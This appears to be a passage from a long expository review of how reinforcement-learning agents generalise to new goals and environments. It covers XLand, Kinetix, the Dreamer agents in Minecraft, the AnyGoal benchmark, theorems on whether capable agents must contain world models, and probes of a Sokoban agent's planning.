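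Training also influenced what the agents took a name to mean. In one test, an agent learned a name from one example of an unfamiliar category and then had to pick up a different example. It succeeded 55% of the time. An agent whose training episodes had also required extending names in this way succeeded 88% of the time. One example doesn't settle whether "dax" means that object or its whole category, and the second agent had learned in training to apply the word to the category.

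### Later tests

DeepMind did not release XLand, so Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) built *XLand-MiniGrid*, a free version on a two-dimensional grid. Their agent can't see the rules. Unlike AdA, it can't see the goal either and has to infer it from reward. In one task, placing a blue pyramid next to a purple square turns both into a red circle, and the agent earns its reward by placing that circle next to a green one. If it puts the purple square next to a yellow circle instead, it can no longer succeed in that trial.

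A simple agent, given 25 trials per task, still performed well short of the best possible on the most varied set of tasks after a trillion steps. When some types of goal were left out of training, the agent did much worse on them than on familiar types, even in the simplest set of tasks.

A held-out goal type is closer to a new distinction than anything in AdA's 1,000 tests, because the agent has to learn from reward alone that a new kind of condition matters. But Nikulin and colleagues held out only goals, so the agent may already have seen some of the same relations in rules. The agent also used a recurrent network, the design that failed in DeepMind's comparison, so weak memory may explain part of the gap.

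In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested broad training on tasks with no hidden rules. Their agent controls motors and thrusters in two-dimensional physics puzzles, where the goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching any red ones. The agent observes everything that matters, so it needs no memory. After training for 5 billion steps on random puzzles, it solved most of the small hand-made puzzles zero-shot, but far fewer of the large ones.

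In one large puzzle, a car must back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this puzzle never solved it in a billion steps. The general agent solved it about 5% of the time zero-shot, and reliably after a little fine-tuning. Matthews and colleagues stress that this happened in only 2 of the 74 hand-made puzzles. The agent also receives each object's mass as input, so Kinetix can't show whether an agent would discover weight for itself.

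Newer agents learn in context across many simulators. *Vintix II* (2026) tests a transformer that has a few expert demonstrations in its memory on 46 held-out tasks in ten domains. The transformer reached 102% of the demonstrator's score in the driving simulator MetaDrive, 100% in ControlGym, 92% in SinerGym and 78% in CityLearn. However, an agent with demonstrations can do well by imitating them and may not need to discover anything.

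The agents in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) must infer the task from their own experience. More varied training improved their results, but entirely new environments in Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, remained difficult for every method.

Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Adapt*, looked more closely at what a model takes from its memory. They trained a world model on a grid where a hidden rule changes how commands move the agent, for example by rotating them. The model receives up to 256 records, each with an image, an action and the next image, and then predicts the result of another action. It trained on single rules, and the test used pairs of rules that it had never met together. With no records, 31.6% of its predictions were correct, and with 256 records, 69.3% were. A second set of models received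 altered records:

| Records in memory | Correct predictions | Goals reached when planning with the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| Right rules, same layout | 69.1% | 42.3% |
| Right rules, different layout | 69.1% | 40.8% |
| Wrong rules, same layout | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Right rules, actions swapped between records | 40.2% | 7.4% |
| One record repeated 256 times | 36.8% | 8.2% |

The models were clearly using the link between actions and results, because records from another layout helped just as much and records of the wrong rules hurt performance. As training increased, the benefit of the records for reaching goals rose to 45.9 percentage points and then fell to 26.6. Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on the rules it trained on while its predictions for new pairs get worse.

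### Forming a concept or selecting a hypothesis

Most of these successes could come from selection. Training gives the agent a family of possible rules, and the agent uses its experience in the episode to pick one. By Bayes' theorem, a rule that has zero probability before the episode will still have zero probability after it, whatever the evidence. Even a very large family can be limited. XLand 2.0 allows at least 10⁴⁰ tasks, but 133 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one task among 10⁴⁰, and all the tasks involve the same 12 kinds of object and a handful of relations.

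Some of the failures also fit this explanation. In a task called "Spacer tool", AdA has to bring two objects together, but they vanish if it lifts or touches them. The solution is to push them with a third object, which people could do but AdA could not. Using one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand's training tasks. Bauer and colleagues then let AdA experience a successful human demonstration in the first trial. This helped it with short routes, but it still failed at "Spacer tool".

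However, AdA may have failed because the pushing itself is too difficult for it to learn, rather than because it lacks the concept of a tool. Even a version that DeepMind fine-tuned on the hand-written tasks failed. AdA also tended to remember only part of a demonstration that involved three or more rules.

Yan and colleagues report a failure that doesn't depend on motor skill. They tested their world model on an unseen rule under which a gate blocks some horizontal moves. Records of the rule improved the model's predictions overall but worsened them for the blocked moves, where it often predicted that the agent would pass through the gate. The model seems to have used the records to infer a rule closer to those it was trained on.

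One could reply that forming a concept is just selecting one from a rich enough family. A learner that considered every short computer program could select almost any concept. Its main difficulty would then be finding the concept in the time available, a limit similar to Cao and Yang's search budget. A neural network also doesn't store a list of rules with exact probabilities, so it might handle a rule that never came up in training.

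An experiment with weight could help settle the matter. During training, objects would differ in weight, but no goal or rule would depend on it. In the test, a hidden rule would turn the heavier of two cubes into the goal object when the agent brings it to a sphere, while the lighter cube would vanish. The program would shuffle colours and positions before every trial. Otherwise the agent could succeed by remembering which cube worked last time, without any concept of weight. Three measurements would then be useful:

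1. Researchers probe the agent's memory just after it has pushed both cubes, before it has seen the rule. If a linear probe can tell which cube was heavier, the agent already represents weight and only has to find out that it matters.
2. They count successes over many trials. An agent that ignores weight will be right half the time. A second agent, whose training did include rules about weight, shows what is achievable. If only the second agent beats 50%, the first was probably limited to the family of rules from its training.
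3. If the first agent does improve although the probe found nothing, they give it a new task with a different rule about weight, such as one for pyramids. They compare it with a copy whose memory they have wiped. If the agent with its memory intact learns faster, it is reusing what it discovered, which is good evidence that it formed a concept.

Hill and colleagues tested something like the third step with names. Their agent learned to lift objects that had made-up names, and to put objects that had ordinary names on a bed or in a box. They then introduced a new object, called it a dax, and told the agent to put the dax in the box. The agent did much better than chance, although it had never practised putting down anything with a made-up name. It could therefore apply a name it had just learned to a different kind of goal, but the name referred to an object it could already distinguish by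 sight.

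## What do DreamerV3's Minecraft diamonds show about its concepts?

DeepMind's XLand agents learned from rewards and from labelled answers about their goals, which did little to make them represent anything else. An agent that learns to predict its observations may represent much more. DreamerV3 learns a world model by predicting its observations, and trains its policy on sequences that the model generates. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) report in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a hand-made curriculum.

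### Learning from imagined play

At each step t, an *encoder* compresses the observation into a short code zₜ. A recurrent network keeps a running summary hₜ of the past, which it updates from the previous summary, code and action:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

Together, hₜ and zₜ make up the *latent state*. The model predicts zₜ from hₜ alone, before it receives the new observation. It uses the full latent state to predict the reward, to predict whether the episode will continue, and to reconstruct the observation. Training reduces the sum

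L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep.

L_pred measures errors in the reconstruction and in the predictions of reward and continuation. L_dyn measures how far the predicted code is from the actual one, and trains the predictor. L_rep measures the same gap but trains the encoder to produce more predictable codes. L_rep has a small weight because codes are easiest to predict when they contain no information. As a further safeguard, L_dyn and L_rep have no effect when the gap is below about 1.44 bits.

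The policy learns from imagined sequences. Each starts from a recorded moment and runs for about 15 steps, with the policy choosing actions and the model predicting the next latent states and rewards. Fifteen steps are less than a second of Minecraft, so another network, the *critic*, estimates the rewards that would follow. With a discount factor of 0.997, a reward 333 steps away counts for 0.997³³³ ≈ 37% of its full value. During real play, the policy picks each action from the latent state without planning ahead. The new experience then goes back into training.

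### The diamond experiment

A Minecraft player who wants a diamond must first gather materials and make a series of tools. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, lists 12 items that earned a reward. Five involve wood (a log, planks, sticks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe), three involve stone (cobblestone, a furnace and a stone pickaxe) and three involve iron (ore, an ingot and a pickaxe). The last is the diamond. The agent earned 1 point the first time it obtained each item in an episode. It also lost or gained 0.01 points for each heart of health it lost or gained. Each episode took place in a newly generated world and lasted up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes.

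The team trained ten agents for 100 million steps each, which took about nine days per agent on a single graphics processor. All ten found at least one diamond during training. Diamonds remained rare, however, and by the end the agents obtained one in only 0.4% of episodes, or one in 250. Three older algorithms had the same number of steps:

| Algorithm | Average score per episode |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 9.1 |
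| IMPALA | 7.1 |
| Rainbow | 6.3 |
| PPO | 5.1 |

Some of the older algorithms got as far as the iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

The researchers also made the game easier to control. They made blocks break faster than usual, because a policy that chooses its actions partly at random would struggle to hold a button down for long. With a 99% chance of holding it at each step, the policy would last 200 steps only 13% of the time. The agent could craft an item with a single action, without moving a mouse through menus, and each jump command held the key long enough to work. The team also removed a rule that ended the episode as soon as the player broke diamond ore, often before the player had picked up the diamond.

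Some of the agent's concepts were built into its input. Besides an image of 64 × 64 pixels, it received inventory counts for more than 400 types of item, and the largest count of each so far in the episode. Iron ingots and iron ore had separate counts, so the agent didn't have to discover the difference between holding one and holding the other. It still had to learn what trees and ore look like and how its actions affect them.

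The same algorithm, with the same settings, also did well on over 150 other tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots, but the team trained a new agent for each task. In an article that Scientific American (2025) republished, the computer scientist Keyon Vafa likewise describes the achievement as one algorithm that can learn many tasks. Each Minecraft agent pursued one fixed reward throughout training and testing, so the diamonds are evidence of generalisation to new worlds, not to new goals. The policy has no goal input, so it can't be given a different goal.

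### Does reward or prediction shape the representation?

Training a network to make predictions can shape its latent state, because corrections for each error pass back through the network. Hafner and colleagues blocked some of these corrections in two versions of DreamerV3, which they tested on 14 tasks. In one, errors in predicting reward and value no longer changed the latent state, although the reward predictor and critic could still learn to make predictions from it. In the other, errors in reconstructing the observation no longer changed the latent state. Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signal, whereas many earlier algorithms learned only from reward and value.

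Learning to reconstruct images makes the model's latent state more likely to contain concepts that the agent has not yet needed to earn reward. A sheep in view affects the image whether or not wool earns points, so the model has to store something about the sheep to reconstruct the image. The latent state could also include a cube's weight, because weight helps the model predict how the cube moves when the agent pushes it.

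The diamond result is limited evidence about DreamerV3's concepts. The reconstruction loss gives more weight to things that change many pixels, so the model may neglect a small object that matters greatly to a later goal. L_rep also encourages the model to leave out details that are hard to predict. And the model cannot learn a property that never affects its observations, such as the weight of cubes that the agent never pushes.

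The ablation also measured success on the tasks the agents were trained on. Even with the corrections from reward blocked, reward still determined what the policy did and therefore which observations the model learned to predict. An agent that earns points for mining will spend much of its time underground, so its model will be trained less on predicting sheep.

### Dreamer 4 and recorded play

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play by OpenAI contractors. It did not interact with the game during training. Its world model, a transformer with 2 billion weights, first learned to predict the recordings. The team then trained it to predict the players' actions and rewards for given tasks, and finally improved the policy through play simulated by the world model.

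Unlike DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 has a goal input. The input is a list of 20 numbers, one for each task, such as "mine iron ore" or "craft sticks". During the test, the researchers supplied the plan, a fixed sequence of 25 instructions that led from gathering ten logs to mining diamonds. The agent had trained on every task in the plan. The list has no number for other tasks, such as mining gold. Hafner and colleagues say that text descriptions could easily replace the list, but they did not test this.

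Dreamer 4 worked from images alone and used an ordinary mouse and keyboard, even for crafting. The researchers tested each agent in 1,000 one-hour episodes. The agents below all learned from the same collection of recordings and followed the same instructions:

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies players, network trained from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
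| Copies players, starts from the vision-language model Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Copies players, starts from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4, which adds imagined play | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

The comparison between the first and third agents is more informative about concepts than the diamonds are. Both agents copied players' actions, but the third, which had already learned to predict video, made an iron pickaxe 28 times as often. Its world model had also trained on recordings that the first agent did not use, so the gain isn't purely from prediction. Still, the result suggests that predicting video produces distinctions useful for acting.

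Hafner and colleagues also tested Dreamer 4's world model directly by having a person play inside it, with the model generating each new image in response to the person's mouse and keyboard. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, including digging a pit, building a wall and riding a boat. The best earlier model, Oasis, allowed only five. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis often filled in large structures that the player had not built. Dreamer 4's main weaknesses were its memory, which covers only 9.6 seconds, and its inventory screens, where items sometimes changed for no reason.

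### Do the effects of actions carry over?

Most video has no record of which buttons the player pressed. To find out how many such records Dreamer 4 needs, the team trained versions of it on all the video but included the actions for only part of it. They scored the generated images with PSNR, which compares individual pixels, and SSIM, which compares local structure. On the scale below, 0% is the score of a model trained without actions and 100% is that of a model trained with all of them.

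| Actions available in training | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
| Only those from the Overworld, tested elsewhere | 76% | 80% |

The last row is the closest to a test of concept reuse. Minecraft's main region, the Overworld, has forests, deserts and oceans. The Nether is full of lava and red blocks, and the End has yellow blocks and black towers. The model was trained on video from all three regions, but the video came with actions only for the Overworld. It still predicted much of what the same actions would do in the other two regions. Apparently, what it had learned about actions such as turning or walking was not tied to the Overworld's scenery.

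When the researchers left all Nether videos out of training, the model generated poor images from Nether starting points. It could therefore combine familiar actions with familiar scenery in new ways, but it could not handle scenery missing from its training data. The test also covers only 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, which is enough to show a turn or a few steps but not the result of a long task.

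### Testing world models on goals that the data did not serve

Every recording in Dreamer 4's dataset comes from a player who was trying to do something. This can mislead a world model. Suppose an agent moves along a corridor with a purple cube at position 0, and in every recording an expert walks to the cube. The expert steps right (+1) from negative positions and left (−1) from positive ones. Two very different models fit these recordings perfectly:

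- The new position is the old position plus the action.
- The new position is one step closer to the cube, whatever the action.

Now the agent receives the goal "keep away from purple". It is at −2 and considers stepping left. The first model predicts −3, which is correct, and the second predicts −1. An agent that plans with the second model won't find a way to move away from the cube. The recordings include both this position and this action, but never together.

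In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure this problem. They trained world models on expert play in four simulated tasks and tested them on eight variants with new goals. In Push-T, for example, the expert pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. In variants of this task, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block (Avoid-T), lay the block across the target the other way round (Stack-T), or push the block away from the target (Anti-goal). Statistical checks confirmed that each position, angle and action was common in the training data, so only their combinations were unusual.

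To plan, the computer used each model to predict the results of 300 action sequences, kept the best 30, generated new sequences similar to those, and repeated this 30 times. The goal was always a state 25 steps away.

Nam and colleagues tested five models that work from images. LeWorldModel learns its own image features. DINO-WM uses features from a network that others had already trained on a large collection of images. The Sensorimotor World Model also learns to work out which action led from one state to the next. For comparison, the team trained predictors that received exact positions and angles in place of images. The table gives success rates for these three image models and one of the exact-state predictors:

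| Task | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM | Sensorimotor World Model | Exact-state predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (trained) | 85% | 74% | 85% | 93% |
| Avoid-T | 27% | 11% | 85% | 100% |
| Stack-T | 46% | 41% | 32% | 71% |
| Anti-goal | 57% | 42% | 51% | 81% |
| Insert-Peg (trained) | 27% | 35% | 70% | 74% |
| Avoid-Peg | 28% | 37% | 74% | 92% |
| Extract-Peg | 6% | 11% | 24% | 17% |

The exact-state predictor did better on the avoidance goals than on the tasks it had trained for, so it did not make the corridor mistake to any serious degree. LeWorldModel and DINO-WM failed on Avoid-T, even though it only requires moving through empty space. Much of their difficulty must therefore come from how they represent images. Nam and colleagues point out that a familiar block and a familiar agent position can together make an unfamiliar image.

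All four models did worse when the new goal involved moving an object. The exact-state predictor's one-step prediction error was 476 times as large on Stack-T as on Push-T. That ratio exaggerates the difference because the error on Push-T was almost zero, but the fall in success from 93% to 71% is substantial. Some of the fall may reflect harder tasks. Testing a planner with a perfect simulator would show how much, but the results don't include one.

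Nam and colleagues also looked for signs that models ignore actions. They held a state fixed, swapped in other familiar actions, and measured how much LeWorldModel's internal activity changed. It changed less in states where the expert nearly always took the same action, such as on the way to the block in Push-T. They caution that low sensitivity doesn't by itself mean a prediction is wrong.

### How a model could cope with new combinations

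One remedy is to mix recordings of people or agents with different goals. Nam and colleagues note that it is hard to tell when such a mixture covers enough, and that the missing recordings may be impossible to collect. They therefore suggest building models in which each part of the next state depends on only a few things, since these models need less coverage.

Suppose a hand and four objects can each be in ten places, and the hand has four actions. There are 10⁵ × 4 = 400,000 combinations of positions and actions. But the hand's next position depends only on its current position and the action, which makes 40 cases. If objects don't collide with one another, each object's next position depends only on the hand's position, its own position and the action, which makes 400 cases per object. A model that learned these rules separately would need to see 40 + 4 × 400 = 1,640 cases, and could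 then predict all 400,000 combinations.

Nam and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can handle new combinations if it has learned the right rules and the new goal requires only familiar inputs to each rule. The model must also recognise whether the hand is moving freely, touching an object or gripping it, because different rules apply in each case. They have not built such a model or shown that one can discover these rules from expert recordings. The rules also wouldn't cover kinds of contact missing from the recordings. For example, in one of their variants, a robot has to grip a cube by opposite edges, but the recorded robot always gripped it by its faces.

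The Sensorimotor World Model suggests a more modest remedy, which is to train the model to infer actions so that it must represent what actions change. The model kept its success rate on both avoidance goals in the table but did much worse on the three goals that involve moving objects, so this training is not enough.

### A store of concepts or a record of past goals?

To give DreamerV3 a new goal, a researcher could keep the world model, train a new reward predictor on latent states labelled with the new reward, and train a new policy in imagination. The ablation and Dreamer 4's results with the Nether support the idea that a world model's concepts can be reused for any later goal. *AnyGoal* supports a more pessimistic view, in which the model is accurate only in situations the agent reached while pursuing past goals. Both views can be partly right, because a model can represent the purple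 cube well and still mispredict what happens when the agent backs away from it.

Nam and colleagues tested neither Dreamer agent, so it is uncertain how far *AnyGoal* applies to them. Dreamer 4's recordings include long stretches of free play by many people, so they probably cover more combinations than a single expert's recordings would. Dreamer 4's designers also took steps to keep goals out of its predictions. The task input can affect the policy but not the predicted images, and the world model trains on a random sample of the recordings because a sample chosen for its successes would make the predictions too optimistic.

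DreamerV3 gathers its own experience, including its early mistakes, which should help it learn what happens when actions go wrong. However, Hafner and colleagues stored only its most recent 5 million steps. By the end of a 100-million-step run, it was training on the last 5% of its experience, collected when its policy was already good at seeking the 12 milestones. The weights may retain some of what it learned earlier, but training includes no test of this.

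Imagined practice makes gaps in the model more harmful, because a policy trained to seek high predicted reward may find places where the prediction is wrong. DreamerV3 can correct such errors by trying its plans in the real game. Dreamer 4 can't, so Hafner and colleagues keep its policy within reasonable behaviour by penalising it for straying too far from a policy that copies the recorded players. If a new goal required behaviour unlike anything in the recordings, the same penalty would pull the agent back towards what players did to pursue their own goals.

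## How can we tell whether an agent has a model of its world?

The Dreamer agents have a world model because their designers built one in. Many other agents are *model-free*, meaning they learn a policy from reward and have no separate part for predicting what will happen. They may still learn much of the information a world model would contain. This matters when an agent is given a new goal, because information about what each action does can help with any goal, whereas a habit may help only with the goal it was learned for.

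Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers use the term "world model" loosely, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. A stricter definition, which makes the question testable, is that an agent has a world model if we can recover from it, at least approximately, the probability of each next state given the current state and an action.

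### A theorem about capable agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that does well enough on a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its world, however it was trained. Their theorem applies to a world with finitely many states and at least two actions. The probability P that taking action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes, and the agent always sees the full state. The agent can also get from any state to any other, which rules out traps like the chasms that caught the XLand agents.

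A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the door, then open it, then return to the charger". Each sub-goal specifies whether the agent must achieve it now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can also join several sequences with "or". Its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.04, for example, an agent must succeed at least 48% of the time on a goal that the best policy achieves 50% of the time.

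Under these conditions, a researcher can estimate every P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, the bound is √(0.5/48) ≈ 0.10 at a goal depth of 51 and √(0.5/192) ≈ 0.05 at a depth of 201. The bound also applies to much weaker agents if they can handle deeper goals. An agent with δ = 0.9 may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, but at a depth of 2,001 its choices would still determine P to within 0.05.

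### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof uses either-or goals that force the agent to bet on an outcome. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. A researcher gives it a goal with two options:

- Press the left button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times.
- Press the right button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

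The robot closes the door after each success and tries again. Nothing it does after pressing a button changes the odds, so its only real decision is which button to press. The researcher repeats the test with different values of k:

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
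| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The better button changes at k = 3, so the researcher estimates P as 3/10. A robot that pressed the left button at k = 2 would succeed 38% of the time instead of 62%, which is a failure rate of 0.38. A robot with δ = 0.04 therefore can't make this mistake. With more pushes, the two buttons' chances of success are closer together near the switch, and the robot may switch slightly too early or too late. But each unit of k then changes the estimate less, so the estimate still improves. Each push adds two sub-goals and the button adds one, so a depth of 201 corresponds to 100 pushes.

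The procedure takes only the agent's policy as input, so the researcher doesn't need to look inside the robot or train a probe on it. Richens and colleagues argue that this avoids a common ambiguity with probes, where the information might be partly in the probe and not in the agent. The same procedure works for every agent that meets the conditions.

They tested a simplified version in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned from a random walk of 500 to 10,000 steps, and they trained ten agents for each length. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities:

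| Steps of experience | Goals of depth 10 | Goals of depth 50 | Goals of depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them, yet the procedure still worked well on average. However, each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with those estimates, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent already has. It gives no direct evidence that model-free agents have one. Beyond a depth of 50, using deeper goals hardly reduced the error, but giving the agents more experience did, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own estimates.

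### Agents with only immediate goals

A second theorem covers agents whose goals must all come true at the next step. Such an agent is optimal if it picks the action most likely to work, and it doesn't need to know how likely that is. If pushing, pulling and kicking a door all open it equally often, every choice is optimal, whether the door opens 1% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't infer any limits on the transition probabilities from the policy of such an agent, even when it is optimal. At most, the agent's choices show how it ranks the actions.

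An agent can't use this shortcut for longer goals because it must compare sequences of events. For example, to choose between a repair that depends on luck at three steps and a long walk to find an engineer, the agent needs at least a rough idea of the odds.

### What the theorem implies for new goals

The proof requires the agent to be good only at the either-or goals, not at every goal of depth n. The door example used about ten goals to estimate one probability. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions, so at ten goals each, about 20,000 goals would cover it. These are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, and they all have the same simple form.

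An agent that is competent at these goals must contain enough information, in principle, to achieve any other goal over the same states. Someone could extract the probabilities and give them to a planning program. The program could even handle goals that no task vector can express, such as visiting each object an odd number of times, because it can count the visits itself. Richens and colleagues suggest that this could explain how agents trained on simple tasks gain abilities they weren't trained for.

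But the theorem establishes only that the information exists, and Richens and colleagues say that it does not show how the agent uses it. Suppose the robot has merely memorised a list of which button to press for each k. A researcher can still work out from the list that the door opens about 30% of the time. The robot itself may have no way to combine the entries into a plan for a new goal, so the list is not a reusable concept.

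The bound also allows large relative errors for rare events. For P = 0.01, δ = 0.04 and a depth of 101, the bound is about 0.014, which is larger than P. That depth corresponds to 50 attempts, and an accident with a probability of 0.01 has a 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% chance of never happening in 50 attempts. An agent that treats the accident as impossible would therefore still make the better bet on every either-or goal about it. With 100 attempts, the chance of no accident falls to 37%, and the same agent would make the worse bet when choosing between no accidents and at least one.

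A more basic limit is that the theorist supplies the list of states. Take the goal "fetch the heavier cube". If the states include weight, the theorem assumes that the agent can observe weight and accept goals about it. If the states leave out weight but it affects how the cubes move, the theorem's conditions fail, because the next state depends on something missing from the current one. If the states leave out weight and it affects nothing, the recovered model won't contain it. The theorem doesn't show in any of these cases that the agent would acquire a new distinction, so it mainly concerns new combinations.

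Adapting to a new environment takes more knowledge than adapting to a new goal. Richens and colleagues conclude this by combining their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt about agents that adapt to changes in their environment. Suppose a lamp and a light sensor in a room always match. The transition probabilities can be the same whether the lamp controls the sensor or the sensor controls the lamp. An agent that only pursues goals in this room can ignore the difference. But if someone covers the sensor, the agent can predict whether the lamp will go out only if it has learned which one controls the other.

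### Agents that cannot see everything

The original theorem requires the agent to see the full state and always make the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions. Agents may now choose partly at random, as long as δ is below ½. At δ = ½, an agent could toss a coin for every either-or goal, and its choices would contain no information. The new bound is looser, at about 0.076 instead of 0.051 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.04 and 100 pushes.

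Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. Written out in full, the goal with ten pushes joins 1,024 sequences, one for each pattern of openings and failures. The new proof needs only goals that join two sequences, such as "press left and the door opens once, or press right and it stays shut s times in a row". If P = 0.3, the right button is better for s = 3, since 0.7³ = 0.343, and the left button is better for s = 4, since 0.7⁴ = 0.240. If an agent always chooses the better button, these two choices show that P is between 0.276 and 0.318.

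The result for agents with limited observations applies even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the true states and set no time limit. The agent can act at random until it has pushed the door often enough, so it needs P only to choose the first button. It may achieve the goal without being able to tell. If goals refer to observations instead, the result no longer holds, because an agent that always sees the same thing can be optimal without any information about the door.

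*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) avoids this oddity by using bets about what the agent will observe. Its theorem also requires only a low average failure rate, so an agent can fail completely at some goals, as the agents in the 20-state experiment did. Suppose a robot pushes a cube, which moves either slowly or quickly, and the robot must then bet on whether another push will move the cube across a line. The chance is 20% if the cube moved slowly and 80% if it moved quickly. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it must bet the same way in both, and it will win only half its bets if the cases are equally common. The best policy wins 80%, so the robot can do well only if its memory differs between the two cases.

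This comes closer to explaining how an agent could acquire a concept such as weight. Nobody has to include weight in a list of states, because the agent needs whatever information makes its predictions accurate. But it needs information about weight only if its bets depend on weight. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

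An agent may need such a memory even if nobody asks it for a prediction. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider agents that act in several environments without being told which one they are in. AdA faced a similar problem in XLand 2.0, where it had to work out hidden rules. Suppose all good policies lead to the same junction, where the agent should turn left in one environment and right in the other. Let g be the reward lost by a wrong turn, ρ the probability of reaching the junction, t the number of steps it takes, and ε the most reward the agent loses overall compared with the best policy. The distance between the two distributions of memory contents at the junction is then at least

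1 − 2ε / (ργᵗg),

where 0 means that the distributions are identical and 1 means that they don't overlap. With g = 0.5, ρ = 1, γᵗ = 0.9 and ε = 0.045, the distance is at least 0.8.

Yamin and colleagues stress that different memories don't necessarily contain the full rules of each environment. A single mark meaning "turn left here" would be enough. They prove that one can recover the local transition probabilities only when the memory contains enough information to estimate the values of a range of extra goals that test what each action does. An agent's success in several environments is therefore weaker evidence for a world model than success on many different goals.

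### Agents that are competent only in places

Real agents are usually good at some goals and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is unavoidable for any imperfect agent that always makes the same choice in the same state for a given goal. For any failure rate below 1, such an agent will fail more often than that on some sufficiently deep goal, so no such rate can be guaranteed for all goals at every depth.

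Their alternative is to check one transition at a time. They ask the agent to choose between goals that require a given transition to occur exactly r times or exactly r + 1 times. If its choices are consistent with a low failure rate, they certify that transition. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

( 1/(2(n + 1)) + δP(1 − P) ) / (1 − 2δ),

where n is the number of attempts. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.04 and 100 attempts, this is about 0.016, less than a third of the original bound.

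However, the check requires the true probability, or a very good estimate of it. Lu and colleagues prove that this requirement can't be dropped. If an agent does badly on a set of goals, there is always a slightly different imaginary world in which the same behaviour would count as good, so an observer who sees only the behaviour might recover that world's probabilities instead of the real ones. The method is therefore suitable for auditing an agent in a simulator, where the designers already know the true probabilities, but not for learning about an unfamiliar world from an agent's behaviour.

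Lu and colleagues also tested whether certification predicts how well an agent achieves new goals. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, and a pen and some paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to fetch the pen and write on the paper. The two goals have the same form, so the difference came from what the agent had learned about particular places. This resembles the *AnyGoal* results, in which world models failed on unfamiliar combinations of familiar situations and actions. As in the earlier experiment, though, the agent planned with an explicit model, so its failures followed fairly directly from the gaps in that model.

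### Reading and changing a plan

A researcher can also look for a world model in an agent's internal activity. This can work even if the agent is not very capable, since an agent may plan badly even when its network contains accurate information. But the researcher must guess which concepts to look for.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, a player on an 8 × 8 grid pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no explicit world model and trained for 250 million steps. Its network has three layers of memory, each laid out like the board with 32 numbers for every square. The network updates these layers three times before each move.

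The researchers trained linear probes to read two things from the numbers for a square:

- whether the agent will step onto that square later, and from which direction
- whether it will push a box off that square later, and in which direction

The researchers got the correct answers for the probes by watching how the agent played the rest of each puzzle. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network's activity contained information about the agent's future moves and their effects. When plotted on the board, the probes' readings usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths appeared to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that was blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the readings predicted its later behavior more accurately.

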